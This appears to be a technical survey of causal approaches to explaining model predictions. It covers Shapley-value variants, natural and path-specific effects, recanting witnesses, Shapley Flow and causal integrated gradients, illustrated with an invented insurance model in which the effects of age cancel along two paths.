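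Causal information does not guarantee a clear answer either. *CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) applies the causal version to a model's prediction error over a whole dataset. With squared error, its formula gives age a score of 0.181 and mileage −0.003 in the insurance example. Predicting from mileage alone, with age set to its average, is worse than using no features, because it leaves out the contribution that normally offsets mileage. This measure detects the dependence on age but makes mileage look useless.

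### Should an explanation describe the model or the data?

Marginal and conditional Shapley values agree only when the features are independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Part of this disagreement comes from a dispute over what an explanation should describe.

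Janzing and colleagues want to describe the model, and they distinguish a feature of a real person from the number fed into the algorithm. Changing that number leaves the other inputs as they were, so the unknown inputs should come from the whole population, which gives the marginal Shapley value. In their example, a model returns one binary input and ignores a second, identical one. The ignored input has a marginal Shapley value of zero, but its conditional Shapley value is +0.25 or −0.25, half of the total credit.

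Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) argue in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume it is related to the outcome. They propose that a feature should count as important only if it is. In their simplest example, one input is a signal plus noise and the other is the same noise alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first and recovers the signal perfectly. The second input has no association with the outcome, yet in a slightly more general version of this setup, partial dependence, permutation importance, and both marginal and conditional Shapley values all give it credit, while the M-plot is flat. The concern is reasonable, because a doctor who took the noise input for a sign of disease would be mistaken.

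But a definition based on association also excludes causes whose effects cancel. If the insurer's coefficient on age were 0.56, age would have no association with the prediction, and Wilming and colleagues would not count it as important. Association alone would not distinguish age, which affects claims along two paths, from the noise input in their example, which does not affect the outcome.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their population averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. For a linear model this result is close to guaranteed,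 because marginal values measure exactly what happens when an average replaces an input. The result supports using marginal values to explain the bank's formula, but it is weaker evidence for using them to advise applicants, because someone who pays off a debt may change several other inputs too.

Chen and colleagues' other experiment favours conditional values. They took gene activity from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. A ranking by conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also gave weight to genes correlated with the selected ones. This ranking is more useful to a biologist choosing genes to test than an accurate account of which genes the model selected.

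Conditional Shapley values can also reveal that a model's inputs act as proxies for a feature it was not given. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received a nonzero conditional Shapley value because it correlates with inputs that the model does use, such as waist circumference. An auditor could use these values to check for proxies of an excluded sensitive feature, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can do the same.

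Janzing and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of whether a model uses a feature, because we can answer it by changing the input. But the marginal value of age would be 0.6x whether or not mileage offset it, so we can't use it to tell what happens to real drivers as they age.

### When effects cancel across people

A flat average can arise without any opposing paths. Suppose, in another invented model, that each extra unit of age raises the prediction by 0.6 for urban drivers and lowers it by 0.6 for rural drivers. The two groups are equally large, and age affects no other input. The partial dependence curve is flat because the two slopes average to zero, yet age has a clear effect on each driver's prediction, along a single path.

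*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced a plot that reveals this cancellation. An analyst draws one curve per person instead of an average, showing how that person's prediction changes as the feature varies and the other inputs stay fixed. Here, half of the curves rise and half fall. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) shifts the curves to meet at a common point, which makes differences in slope easier to see.

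In the original insurance example, these individual curves are parallel lines with a slope of 0.60. If mileage responds to age, they are parallel lines with a slope of 0.04. The two kinds of cancellation therefore leave different evidence:

| | Slopes with other inputs fixed | Slopes with mileage responding | Average of the fixed-input slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing paths | All 0.60 | All 0.04 | 0.60 |
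| Opposite effects in two groups | +0.60 or −0.60 | +0.60 or −0.60 | 0 |

Both can occur in one model, so parallel curves in one plot do not rule out opposing paths, and crossing curves do not prove that they exist.

Averaging absolute values is another remedy, but it works only if the analyst takes the absolute values before adding the quantities that cancel. In the two-group model, the mean slope is zero but the mean absolute slope is 0.60. With opposing paths, the mean absolute total effect is still 0.04 because the two path effects have already cancelled within each person.

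Global rankings by Shapley value usually average absolute values too, as Chen and colleagues do with their genes. Plain averages would be useless for ranking, because in a linear model every feature's marginal Shapley values average to zero, with people above the mean balancing people below it. For age in the insurance example, the mean absolute value is 0.48 with marginal Shapley values and 0.03 with causal Shapley values that put age first. The causal average therefore hides the model's dependence on age even though it uses absolute values.

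Averaging also creates a gap in Cheng and colleagues' theorem linking a model's response to direct causes in the world. According to the theorem, under assumptions that include faithfulness, the average effect of editing an input is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. But a direct cause can raise the outcome for some people and lower it for others, so the signed average can be zero. Faithfulness does not rule this out when the features are correlated. The theorem also needs the assumption that individual effects do not average to zero.

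### When conditioning creates an effect

In the insurance example, the coefficient on age is 0.04 when age is the only variable in a regression and 0.60 when mileage is also included. The same pattern can appear when a feature has no effect on the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Measured glucose is:

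glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is coded as 1 or 0, carbohydrates are measured in grams, and 15% of patients have diabetes. One breakfast has no effect on whether a patient has diabetes. But if the glucose reading is 130, the paper's formula gives a patient who ate 20 grams of carbohydrates about a 99% chance of having diabetes, and one who ate 60 grams about a 23% chance, because the larger breakfast already explains much of the reading. Conventional Shapley values condition on glucose in half of the orders, so they associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes.

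Glucose is a collider on the path between breakfast and diabetes, meaning that two variables on that path cause it. Holding a collider constant creates an association between its causes, which is called collider bias. A feature that becomes informative in this way is a suppressor. Holding a mediator constant, as in the insurance example, instead blocks one real causal path and leaves another open. A regression table can look the same in both cases, so an analyst needs the causal graph to tell them apart.

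The distinction also depends on which outcome the analyst studies. Breakfast has no causal path to diabetes, but it has two to a model's prediction of diabetes. In a model that uses both carbohydrates and glucose well, each extra gram of carbohydrates directly lowers the predicted log-odds of diabetes by 0.16. It also raises glucose by 0.4, which raises the predicted log-odds by 0.16. The two effects should cancel exactly, because the model is correcting the glucose reading for breakfast. Carbohydrates therefore do influence the prediction, but their apparent protective effect against the disease is an artefact.

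Martin and Haufe remove the artefact with cc-Shapley values ("causal context"), which still treat the feature under study as observed but treat the other known features as set by intervention. Intervening on glucose breaks its link to breakfast and to diabetes, so a large breakfast no longer explains away high glucose. Carbohydrates then receive a value of zero, and glucose gets the credit for their usefulness as a correction.

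The first of three tests of the method used 3,000 random linear models with eight features and compared the coefficient of one feature before and after adding a second. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, conditioning on it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. A discovery algorithm recovered the causal graphs from the simulated data, so the method did not need to be given them, but the simulations satisfied the algorithm's assumptions of linear effects and non-normal noise.

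The next test used simulated patients whose body mass index raises their risk of diabetes, with glucose and average blood sugar as the other features. Conventional Shapley values associated a high body mass index with a lower risk, while cc-Shapley values correctly associated it with a higher risk. This is the clearest of the three results because the true effect was built into the simulation.

The last test used real measurements of eight proteins, and the target was the level of one of them, PKA. For the protein PKC, conventional values were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association between PKC and PKA seen when PKC is considered alone. For another protein, Jnk, the two methods gave similar values. This test provides weaker evidence because nobody knows the correct values. Agreement with a feature's association on its own is also a poor standard where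 paths may cancel, because cancellation can make that association small. In the insurance example, it is only 0.04.

However, the method still gives a nonzero value to a cause whose paths cancel. In the insurance example, the cc-Shapley value of age is 0.32x, the same as the symmetric causal value. It is the average of 0.04x, from age alone, and 0.6x, from age with mileage set by intervention. If the coefficient on age were 0.56, the paths would cancel exactly, but the value would still be 0.28x. Like the symmetric causal value, though, this single number does not show that two paths oppose each other.

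The method also has practical limits. Martin and Haufe assume that the causal graph is known or recoverable and has no hidden common causes. The number of feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. The values may not add up to the prediction. In the insurance example, age and mileage together receive 0.6x + 0.46m, but the model returns 0.6x + 0.7m.

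## How is the effect carried by one path defined?

In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. This rule fails when the effect of mileage depends on a driver's age, because mileage then has no single coefficient to multiply. A definition that works for any model uses counterfactuals.

Let M(x) be the value of the mediator when the feature is x, and let Y(x, m) be the output when the feature is x and the mediator is m. Putting one inside the other gives:

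Y(x, M(x′))

This is the output with the feature at x and the mediator at the value it would have had if the feature had been x′. When x and x′ are equal, it is the ordinary output for x. When they differ, it is the output for a mixed case, such as an older driver who still drives as far as they would have when younger.

### Direct and indirect effects without coefficients

For a feature that changes from 0 to 1, the main definitions are:

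- pure direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- pure indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- total indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The pure direct effect is the change in the outcome when the feature takes its new value and the mediator keeps its old one. The pure indirect effect is the change when only the mediator takes its new value. The total indirect effect starts with both at their new values and measures how much of the effect disappears when only the mediator returns to its old value. The total direct effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)), is the change due to the feature when the mediator is held at its new value.

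A pure direct effect keeps the mediator at its old value, which can differ from person to person, whereas a controlled direct effect sets it to the same chosen value for everyone. Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. One patient might take aspirin only when treated, and benefit from the drug only in combination with aspirin. If everyone has to take aspirin, the drug's controlled direct effect on this patient is positive. Its pure direct effect is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin. A manufacturer planning a version of the drug that causes no headaches needs the pure direct effect, averaged over patients, because patients would still take their usual amounts of aspirin for other reasons.

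### When the paths interact

Suppose the insurer adds an interaction, so that mileage matters more for older drivers:

f = 0.6·age + 0.7·mileage + 0.5·age·mileage

Mileage is still −0.8·age + U. For a driver with U at its mean of 0, raising age from 0 to 1 changes mileage from 0 to −0.8. The formula then gives four outputs:

| Age | Mileage | Expression | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
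| 1 | 0 | Y(1, M(0)) | 0.60 |
| 0 | −0.8 | Y(0, M(1)) | −0.56 |
| 1 | −0.8 | Y(1, M(1)) | −0.36 |

The pure direct effect is 0.60 and the pure indirect effect is −0.56, as in the linear model. They add up to 0.04, but the total effect is −0.36. The missing −0.40 is the interaction term:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

It comes from the product 0.5 × 1 × (−0.8), which would be zero if either age or mileage stayed the same. Each unit reduction in mileage lowers the prediction by 1.2 for an older driver, compared with 0.7 for a younger one.

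An analyst who wants only two numbers has to allocate the −0.40 between the paths. Changing age first and mileage second gives a direct effect of 0.60 and an indirect effect of −0.96. Changing mileage first gives a direct effect of 0.20 and an indirect effect of −0.56. Both pairs add up to −0.36, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them. Averaging the two orders, as symmetric Shapley values do, is a third convention, which gives a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of −0.76. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) follows the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in keeping the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction term separate.

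The three parts still depend on the starting point. If the same driver's age goes from −1 to 0, the pure direct effect is 1.00, the pure indirect effect is −0.16 and the interaction term is again −0.40, so the total effect is +0.44. The prediction therefore rises until about the average age and then falls. The three parts also depend on the driver. For a driver with a U of 0.72, going from 0 to 1 has a pure direct effect of 0.96, which the other two parts cancel exactly.

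VanderWeele also has a four-part version, described in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. It divides the pure direct effect into a controlled direct effect at a reference value of the mediator and a "reference interaction" that corrects for the choice of that value. With a reference mileage of 1, the pure direct effect of 0.60 divides into a controlled direct effect of 1.10 and a reference interaction of −0.50.

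The effect assigned to each path also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a feature doubles a 10% risk along one path and halves it along another, so that the risk stays at 10%. In percentage points, the pure direct effect is +10, the pure indirect effect is −5 and the interaction term is −5. On a log scale, the two path effects are equal and opposite, and there is no interaction. Steen and Vansteelandt note that nested counterfactuals combine into the total effect on either scale, as a sum of differences or a product of ratios.

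Sometimes the interaction is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins work alone, so both pure effects are zero, while the total direct and total indirect effects each equal the full benefit. Reporting only the pure effects would suggest that neither path matters. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) object to treating the interaction term as a statistical nuisance, because it can carry clinical information.

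### One name for two different quantities

Robins and Greenland defined the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect in 1992. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), in 2001 Pearl kept their definition of the pure direct effect but called it the "natural direct effect". Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect, −0.56 in the example above. VanderWeele and many later writers, including Steen and Vansteelandt, use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect, −0.96 in the same example.

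The pure and total indirect effects can even have opposite signs. If the interaction coefficient were −1 instead of 0.5, the pure indirect effect would still be −0.56, but the total indirect effect would be −0.8 × (0.7 − 1) = +0.24. Two analysts who both reported "the natural indirect effect", one using the pure version and the other the total, would then disagree about whether the paths oppose each other.

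Pearl proved that the total effect equals the pure direct effect minus the pure indirect effect of the reverse change, which explains the mismatch. Here the pure direct effect is 0.60, and giving an older driver a younger driver's mileage raises the prediction by 0.96, so the total effect is 0.60 − 0.96 = −0.36. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so both definitions give the same number. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by writing "pure natural" and "total natural" in full.

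### Choosing a path among several

When a cause acts through more than one mediator, an analyst may want the effect along a single path. In Pearl's definition, each arrow on the chosen path passes on the new value of the variable at its tail, and every other arrow passes on the old value. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the output. This isolates the path without holding any variable on it fixed. Fairness researchers use such definitions. For example, *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) separates gender's direct influence on university admission from its influence through the choice of department.

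Suppose that age also affects whether a driver has a job, J. People with jobs drive more, and rush-hour traffic makes them likelier to have a claim at any given mileage. With claims as the outcome, age now has four paths:

- age → claims
- age → job → claims
- age → mileage → claims
- age → job → mileage → claims

For the path through mileage alone, the counterfactual is Y(0, J(0), M(1, J(0))). Age has its new value only where it directly affects mileage. For the path through job and then mileage, the counterfactual is Y(0, J(0), M(0, J(1))). Mileage depends on the job the driver would have when older, while the risk from rush-hour traffic depends on the job the driver has when younger.

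### The recanting witness

The last expression needs two values of J for the same driver, J(0) and J(1). In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call a variable in this position a recanting witness. The feature affects it, and both a chosen path and an excluded path pass through it. The name compares it to a witness who changes their story.

Avin and colleagues proved that a recanting witness makes the path-specific effect impossible to determine from experiments in general, however large they are. Their proof uses two small models that agree on every possible experiment. To retell it with drivers, remove the arrows from age to mileage and from age to claims, so that age acts only through jobs. Mileage is high exactly when a driver has a job. A driver with a job or high mileage always has a claim, and any other driver has one half of the time. Each population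 consists of three equally large groups:

| Group | Population A: job when younger, when older | Population B: job when younger, when older |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, yes | Yes, yes |
| 2 | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | Yes, no | No, no |

In both populations, ageing lowers the share of drivers with jobs from two thirds to one third and the claim rate from 5/6 to 2/3. The effect through job and then mileage is the change in the younger drivers' claim rate when each driver keeps their job status but has the mileage they would have when older. In population A, every driver then has either a job or high mileage, so the claim rate rises from 5/6 to 1, and the effect is +1/6. In population B, group 3 has neither, so the rate stays at 5/6, and the effect is zero. An experimenter could not tell whether this path raises claims or has no effect, because an experiment measures how many people have jobs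 at each age but not which people would have jobs at both ages.

Only some paths have this problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) moves from the old output to the new one a path at a time in the same four-path graph. Under standard assumptions, the effects of the direct path and of the path through the second mediator alone can be estimated. The effects of the two paths through the first mediator cannot be estimated separately, but their combined effect can. In the driver example, if the job paths through rush-hour risk and through mileage cancelled, the data would therefore show a combined effect near zero without revealing the size of either.

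Avin and colleagues use the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness if an analyst wants to exclude only the path through antibiotics. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so an analyst can exclude the path through painkillers without this difficulty.

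Linear models are an exception, because ageing would change J by the same amount for everyone. J(0) would then determine J(1), and the path effect would again be a product of coefficients. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) uses a different definition of path effects, based on an intervention on the path itself, and shows that these effects can be estimated even when there is a recanting witness. They are different quantities from the nested counterfactual effect, so estimating them does not give its size.

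### What estimation needs

Even with one mediator, nobody observes Y(1, M(0)) for a real driver, who cannot be both older and younger at once. Researchers estimate its average from other drivers with a calculation that Steen and Vansteelandt call the mediation formula. In its simplest form it is:

average of Y(x, M(x′)) = Σ (average of Y given x and m) × (probability of m given x′)

The sum runs over all values m of the mediator. The insurer takes the average claims of older drivers at each mileage and weights each average by how common that mileage is among younger drivers. The calculation gives the right answer only under several assumptions.

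The causal graph has to be correct. If mileage affected employment instead of the other way round, the analyst would need a different formula for the same data. The data also have to include enough comparable cases, since an analyst cannot average the claims of older drivers with high mileage if there are none.

There must be no unmeasured confounding among the feature, the mediator and the outcome. Randomising the feature does not guarantee this, because the mediator is still not random. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss an American trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. To find out how much of any benefit to mental health came from getting a job, researchers had to adjust for earlier depression, which probably affected both employment and later mental health. Adjustment fails if the workshop itself changes a confounder. For instance,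 the workshop might make people more confident, which could both help them find work and directly improve their mood. Confidence would then be a recanting witness.

The last requirement is that, among drivers with the same measured characteristics, the distance a person would drive if younger must be independent of the claims that person would have if older at any given mileage. Researchers call this cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to different hypothetical worlds. The formula needs this assumption because it multiplies two averages from different groups of people. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists similar conditions for the path through the second of two mediators: overlap between the groups, no unmeasured confounding, and cross-world independence.

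That path is sometimes the most useful one to study. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a study of HIV patients in Nigeria, in which Miles and colleagues asked how much of a drug regimen's effect came through patients' adherence, but not through side effects that changed adherence. Side effects come before adherence and lie only on excluded paths, so they are not a recanting witness here. The answer could show whether making the regimen easier to follow would help, even if its side effects stayed the same.

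### Can anyone test a cross-world claim?

Critics object that no experiment could reveal a violation of cross-world independence, because no one can observe both worlds for the same person. Robins and Thomas Richardson distinguish causal models that make only claims an experiment could check in principle from models that also relate different hypothetical worlds. Some critics add that a direct effect has no clear meaning unless someone can say how to block the path through the mediator.

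Cross-world independence follows if the error terms in the structural equations for mileage and claims are independent. But the independence of the error terms across worlds is just as untestable as the assumption it is meant to justify.

Robins and Richardson give a more persuasive reply, replacing the two worlds with a possible experiment. Suppose a treatment has two components, one that affects only the mediator and one that affects the outcome by every other route. The components normally occur together, but if an experimenter could separate them, Y(1, M(0)) would be the outcome with the mediator's component switched off and the other switched on. Placebo trials already separate components in this way. Patients who take a pill expect to improve, and a placebo creates that expectation without the active chemical. But side effects can reveal who has the real drug, so some trials use placebos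 that imitate those side effects.

The reply works only when someone can name the two components. Steen and Vansteelandt doubt that anyone could divide the job-search workshop into a part that affects only employment and a part that affects only mood. Ageing seems even harder to divide. In such cases, researchers can calculate the range of values compatible with the data or test how much the estimate changes when the assumption fails. They can also estimate the joint effect through both mediators instead, which needs weaker assumptions about how the mediators relate to each other.

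### When the system is a computer program

The separation that Robins and Richardson describe is easy to make in a program. The insurer's formula reads age and mileage from separate fields, so an analyst can change the age and keep the mileage. If the program also computes the mediator, the analyst runs it once with the old input, saves the mediator's value, and runs it again with the new input and the saved value. If the program uses random numbers, both runs need the same ones. The second run outputs Y(1, M(0)) for this particular case, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate it or make a cross-world assumption.

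Confounding inside the program is no longer a problem. The code determines the graph, so we do not have to guess it. The recanting witness is no longer a problem either, because the program can pass one value of a variable along one arrow and a different value along another, which an experimenter cannot do with a driver's job.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer has skip connections, which carry information around each component to later layers. According to the paper, these create recanting witnesses everywhere. That would prevent researchers from estimating a path's effect from ordinary experiments, but they can still calculate it in a transformer because anyone with access to the network can set its internal values. Running the old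 input with a component set to its new value gives the pure indirect effect, and running the new input with the component set to its old value gives the total indirect effect.

The interaction term remains. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that, for a smooth output, it equals the product of the change in the component, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the average curvature linking the two. For the insurer, this is −0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.40. They found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from simple programs, but in the language model GPT-2 it was large enough to change the ranking of components.

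The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components have 1,013 subsets of two or more, and each subset can have its own interaction term. Anyone with access to the program can compute a single term, but computing all of them soon becomes impractical as components are added, and a table of single-component effects omits these interactions.

The analyst must also choose the old and new inputs, the scale of the output, and which variables count as mediators. The code determines a graph of individual operations, but an explanation usually groups thousands of them into one component, and a different grouping gives different paths. Combining values from two runs can also put a network into a state that no real input produces. The output is still exactly what the program computes from that state, but it may not reflect anything the program does in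 use.

The part of the graph outside the model is as hard to analyze as before. M(1) for a younger driver depends on how that person will drive. An analyst can calculate it in the running example because the mileage equation gives every driver the same coefficient. If drivers respond to age differently, data on many drivers may be enough to estimate the average response, but M(1) for any one driver remains unknown.

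## How can a model's use of an input feature be split by path?

Anyone with the insurer's formula and the equation for mileage can calculate the two path effects by hand. Most models have no coefficients to read off, so an analyst needs a procedure that estimates the effect along each path from the trained model, a dataset and a causal graph of the features. For a driver of age x in the insurance example, a good procedure should return +0.60x for the direct path from age and −0.56x for the path through mileage, which add up to the total effect of 0.04x.

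### Credit for arrows instead of features

Shapley values divide a prediction among features. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, divide it among the arrows of the causal graph. They treat each arrow as a channel that passes the current value of one variable to the next. Every variable starts at a background value, such as that of an average driver, and ends at the value of the person whose prediction needs explaining. The steps are:

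1. Start at a variable that has no causes in the graph, follow one arrow out of it, and update the variable at the other end.
2. Keep following arrows until the search reaches the prediction, before trying any other branch.
3. Credit the resulting change in the prediction to the path just completed, and so to every arrow on it.
4. Do the same for the remaining paths, then average over the different orders in which the search could take the arrows.

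The averaging matters when inputs can replace each other. If a model returns 1 when either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1, closing only one of the two arrows doesn't change the output. A method that closed each arrow only while the other stayed open would therefore give both inputs zero.

Take the driver with an age of 1 and a U of 0.5, whose mileage is −0.3 and whose prediction is 0.39. Against an average driver, whose prediction is 0, the credits are:

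| Path | Credit |
|---|---|
| age → prediction | +0.60 |
| age → mileage → prediction | −0.56 |
| U → mileage → prediction | +0.35 |

The arrow from mileage to the prediction lies on two of these paths, so its credit is −0.56 + 0.35 = −0.21. Any line across the graph that separates the original causes from the prediction crosses arrows whose credits add up to 0.39. If the line is just before the model, it crosses arrows with credits of 0.60 and −0.21, which are the marginal Shapley values of age and mileage. If it is just after the original causes, the credits are 0.04 for age and 0.35 for U, which are the asymmetric values. Part of the dispute over Shapley values is therefore about where to draw this line.

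Adding up the credits of all paths that share an arrow can bring the cancellation back. Suppose a feature affects a mediator along two routes, with effects of +0.5 and −0.5, and the mediator affects the output along two more with the same two effects. The four complete paths have effects of +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.25. Every arrow lies on one positive and one negative path, so every arrow gets zero credit. The algorithm computes the path credits before it adds them up, so an analyst who worries about cancellation should report the path credits. Wang and colleagues' plots show only the ten arrows with the largest absolute credit, so they would leave out such a feature.

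Wang and colleagues checked the method on linear models, where the coefficients give the right answers. One model came from a random graph of 10 variables. The other predicted survival from 18 measurements in a US health survey of 9,932 people. They compared each feature's direct effect, and what they call its indirect impact, with the truth in 1,000 test cases. As they define it, the indirect impact is the whole change in the output after an intervention on the feature, which is the total effect. The mean absolute errors were:

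| Method | Direct, survey | Direct, simulated | "Indirect", survey | "Indirect", simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional Shapley | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The row of zeros mainly confirms the arithmetic rather than testing the method, because Shapley Flow used the same graph that defined the right answers. The simulated graph contained opposing signs because its coefficients came from a normal distribution centred on zero, which gave any two paths an even chance of having opposite effects. But Wang and colleagues did not report those cases separately.

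They also explained a non-linear survival model's prediction for one 40-year-old, using a 35-year-old as the background. Age raised the predicted risk by 0.10 under marginal values and 0.16 under asymmetric values, so its indirect paths seem to have added to its direct effect. Conditional values gave −0.26, as if being older were protective. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so revealing the true age lowered the expected risk.

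### Curves for direct, indirect and total effects

Loftus and colleagues draw the effects as curves, which suits models whose response is not a straight line. They first use each person's data to recover the unexplained part of each feature, such as U for mileage. Then they move the feature along a range of values and record the predictions in three ways:

- For the **total** curve, the other features respond as the causal model dictates.
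- For the **direct** curve, the other features keep their observed values.
- For the **indirect** curve, the other features respond, but the model still receives the original value of the feature itself.

In the insurance example, these are straight lines with slopes of 0.04, 0.60 and −0.56. The direct curve requires no causal assumptions about drivers. Loftus and colleagues prove that it is identical to the ordinary partial dependence plot whenever the analyst uses the same data for both. Partial dependence plots have therefore always shown a causal quantity, the pure direct effect on the prediction, although their users usually did not describe it that way.

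The indirect curve shows the pure indirect effect, so an interaction appears as a gap between the total curve and the sum of the direct and indirect curves. With the insurer's interacting formula, 0.6·age + 0.7·mileage + 0.5·age·mileage, the gap is −0.40 at an age of 1 for a driver with a U of 0. The plot doesn't assign this gap to either path. Shapley Flow splits it equally between them, giving 0.40 for the direct path and −0.76 for the indirect path.

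The main limitation is that one curve covers all the indirect paths. If age raised the prediction through one mediator and lowered it equally through another, the indirect curve would be flat. A fourth kind of plot, which holds chosen variables at fixed values, can separate some of these paths, but the analyst has to suspect them first.

Loftus and colleagues built opposing signs into their main simulation, as they had in the salary example. A feature X affects a mediator M = X³/2 + noise, and the outcome is Y = M² − X²/2 + noise. Compared with X = 0, the direct effect is −X²/2 and the indirect effect is on average X⁶/4, so they cancel when X is about 1.19 or −1.19. A model with the correct functional form reproduced both curves. A linear regression showed no downward-bending direct effect, and its total curve was cubic because the mediator is cubic in X. Flipping the signs of X and M leaves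 the average Y unchanged, so the regression's true coefficients are zero and its cubic curve would flatten with enough data. Loftus and colleagues compared the curves only visually, reported no error rates, and did not test whether people read the plots correctly.

### Following the graph with gradients

Sampling many orders of arrows takes a lot of computation when a model has thousands of inputs, as in genetics. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a faster method called integrated gradients. The ordinary version moves all the inputs from a baseline to a person's values in small steps along a straight line. At each step, it multiplies the model's sensitivity to an input by the distance that input moved. The input's score is the sum of these products over all the steps. For the driver above, with the average as the baseline, age gets 0.60 and mileage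 gets 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21.

The causal version splits each input's movement into the part its causes account for and a remainder. A second model, called a surrogate, learns to predict each feature from its causes. In the insurance example, it would learn the −0.8. Age then accounts for −0.8 of the movement in mileage, and the remaining +0.5 is the driver's U. Age is credited with 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.56 as an indirect effect, and mileage keeps 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The three figures match those from Shapley Flow. They also match in the interacting formula, where a driver with a U of 0 gets 0.40 and −0.76.

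By default, the method outputs the sum of the direct and indirect parts, which is 0.04 for age. An analyst has to request the two parts separately. Michiels and colleagues rank features by the sum throughout their experiments, so a feature with opposing paths would rank near the bottom.

The basic formula also follows indirect effects for only one step. Suppose age affects mileage only through having a job, and the insurer's model has a field for jobs but gives it no weight. If age changes the job variable by −0.8 and that variable changes mileage one for one, age still has an indirect effect of −0.56. The one-step formula misses this effect because it includes only indirect effects through features that age affects directly and the model uses, and here there are none. It assigns the −0.56 to the job variable and leaves age with 0.60 and nothing to offset it. The amounts still add up to the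 prediction, so the output doesn't show the error. A two-step version fixes this case, and Michiels and colleagues give a formula for any number of steps, although their software stops at two.

The first test used random graphs of 100 to 1,000 features, linked by a mixture of linear, curved and interacting relationships. The target was a linear combination of a fifth of the features. The test compared each method's ranking of the features with a ranking by true causal effect in 100 cases, and was repeated five times. For features with no causes of their own, causal integrated gradients matched the true ranking almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate. Conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse.

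Opposing signs must have occurred in these graphs too, since the coefficients were drawn from between −1 and 1. But the true effect in this test was a total effect, so a method scored well by ranking a feature with cancelling paths low. The test measures how well a method recovers the total of 0.04, but not the separate path effects of 0.60 and −0.56. The graphs were also at most two levels deep, so they barely tested the limit on steps. From 464 features upwards, the researchers cut the Shapley methods' sampling from 10 orders to 4 to save time, which put those competing methods at a disadvantage.

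The second test used simulated gene activity. Each dataset had 10,000 cells and 2,548 genes before filtering, and a neural network predicted how far each cell had developed. The simulator's gene network was known and included 48 transcription factors (genes that regulate other genes). Over five runs, the two-step version with a flexible surrogate was best at ranking the factors that drove the simulation above other genes. A Shapley method that groups correlated features was the best of the seven alternatives. Some genes in the simulation had two regulators with opposite effects, but Michiels and colleagues did not examine the case of one regulator with two opposing paths.

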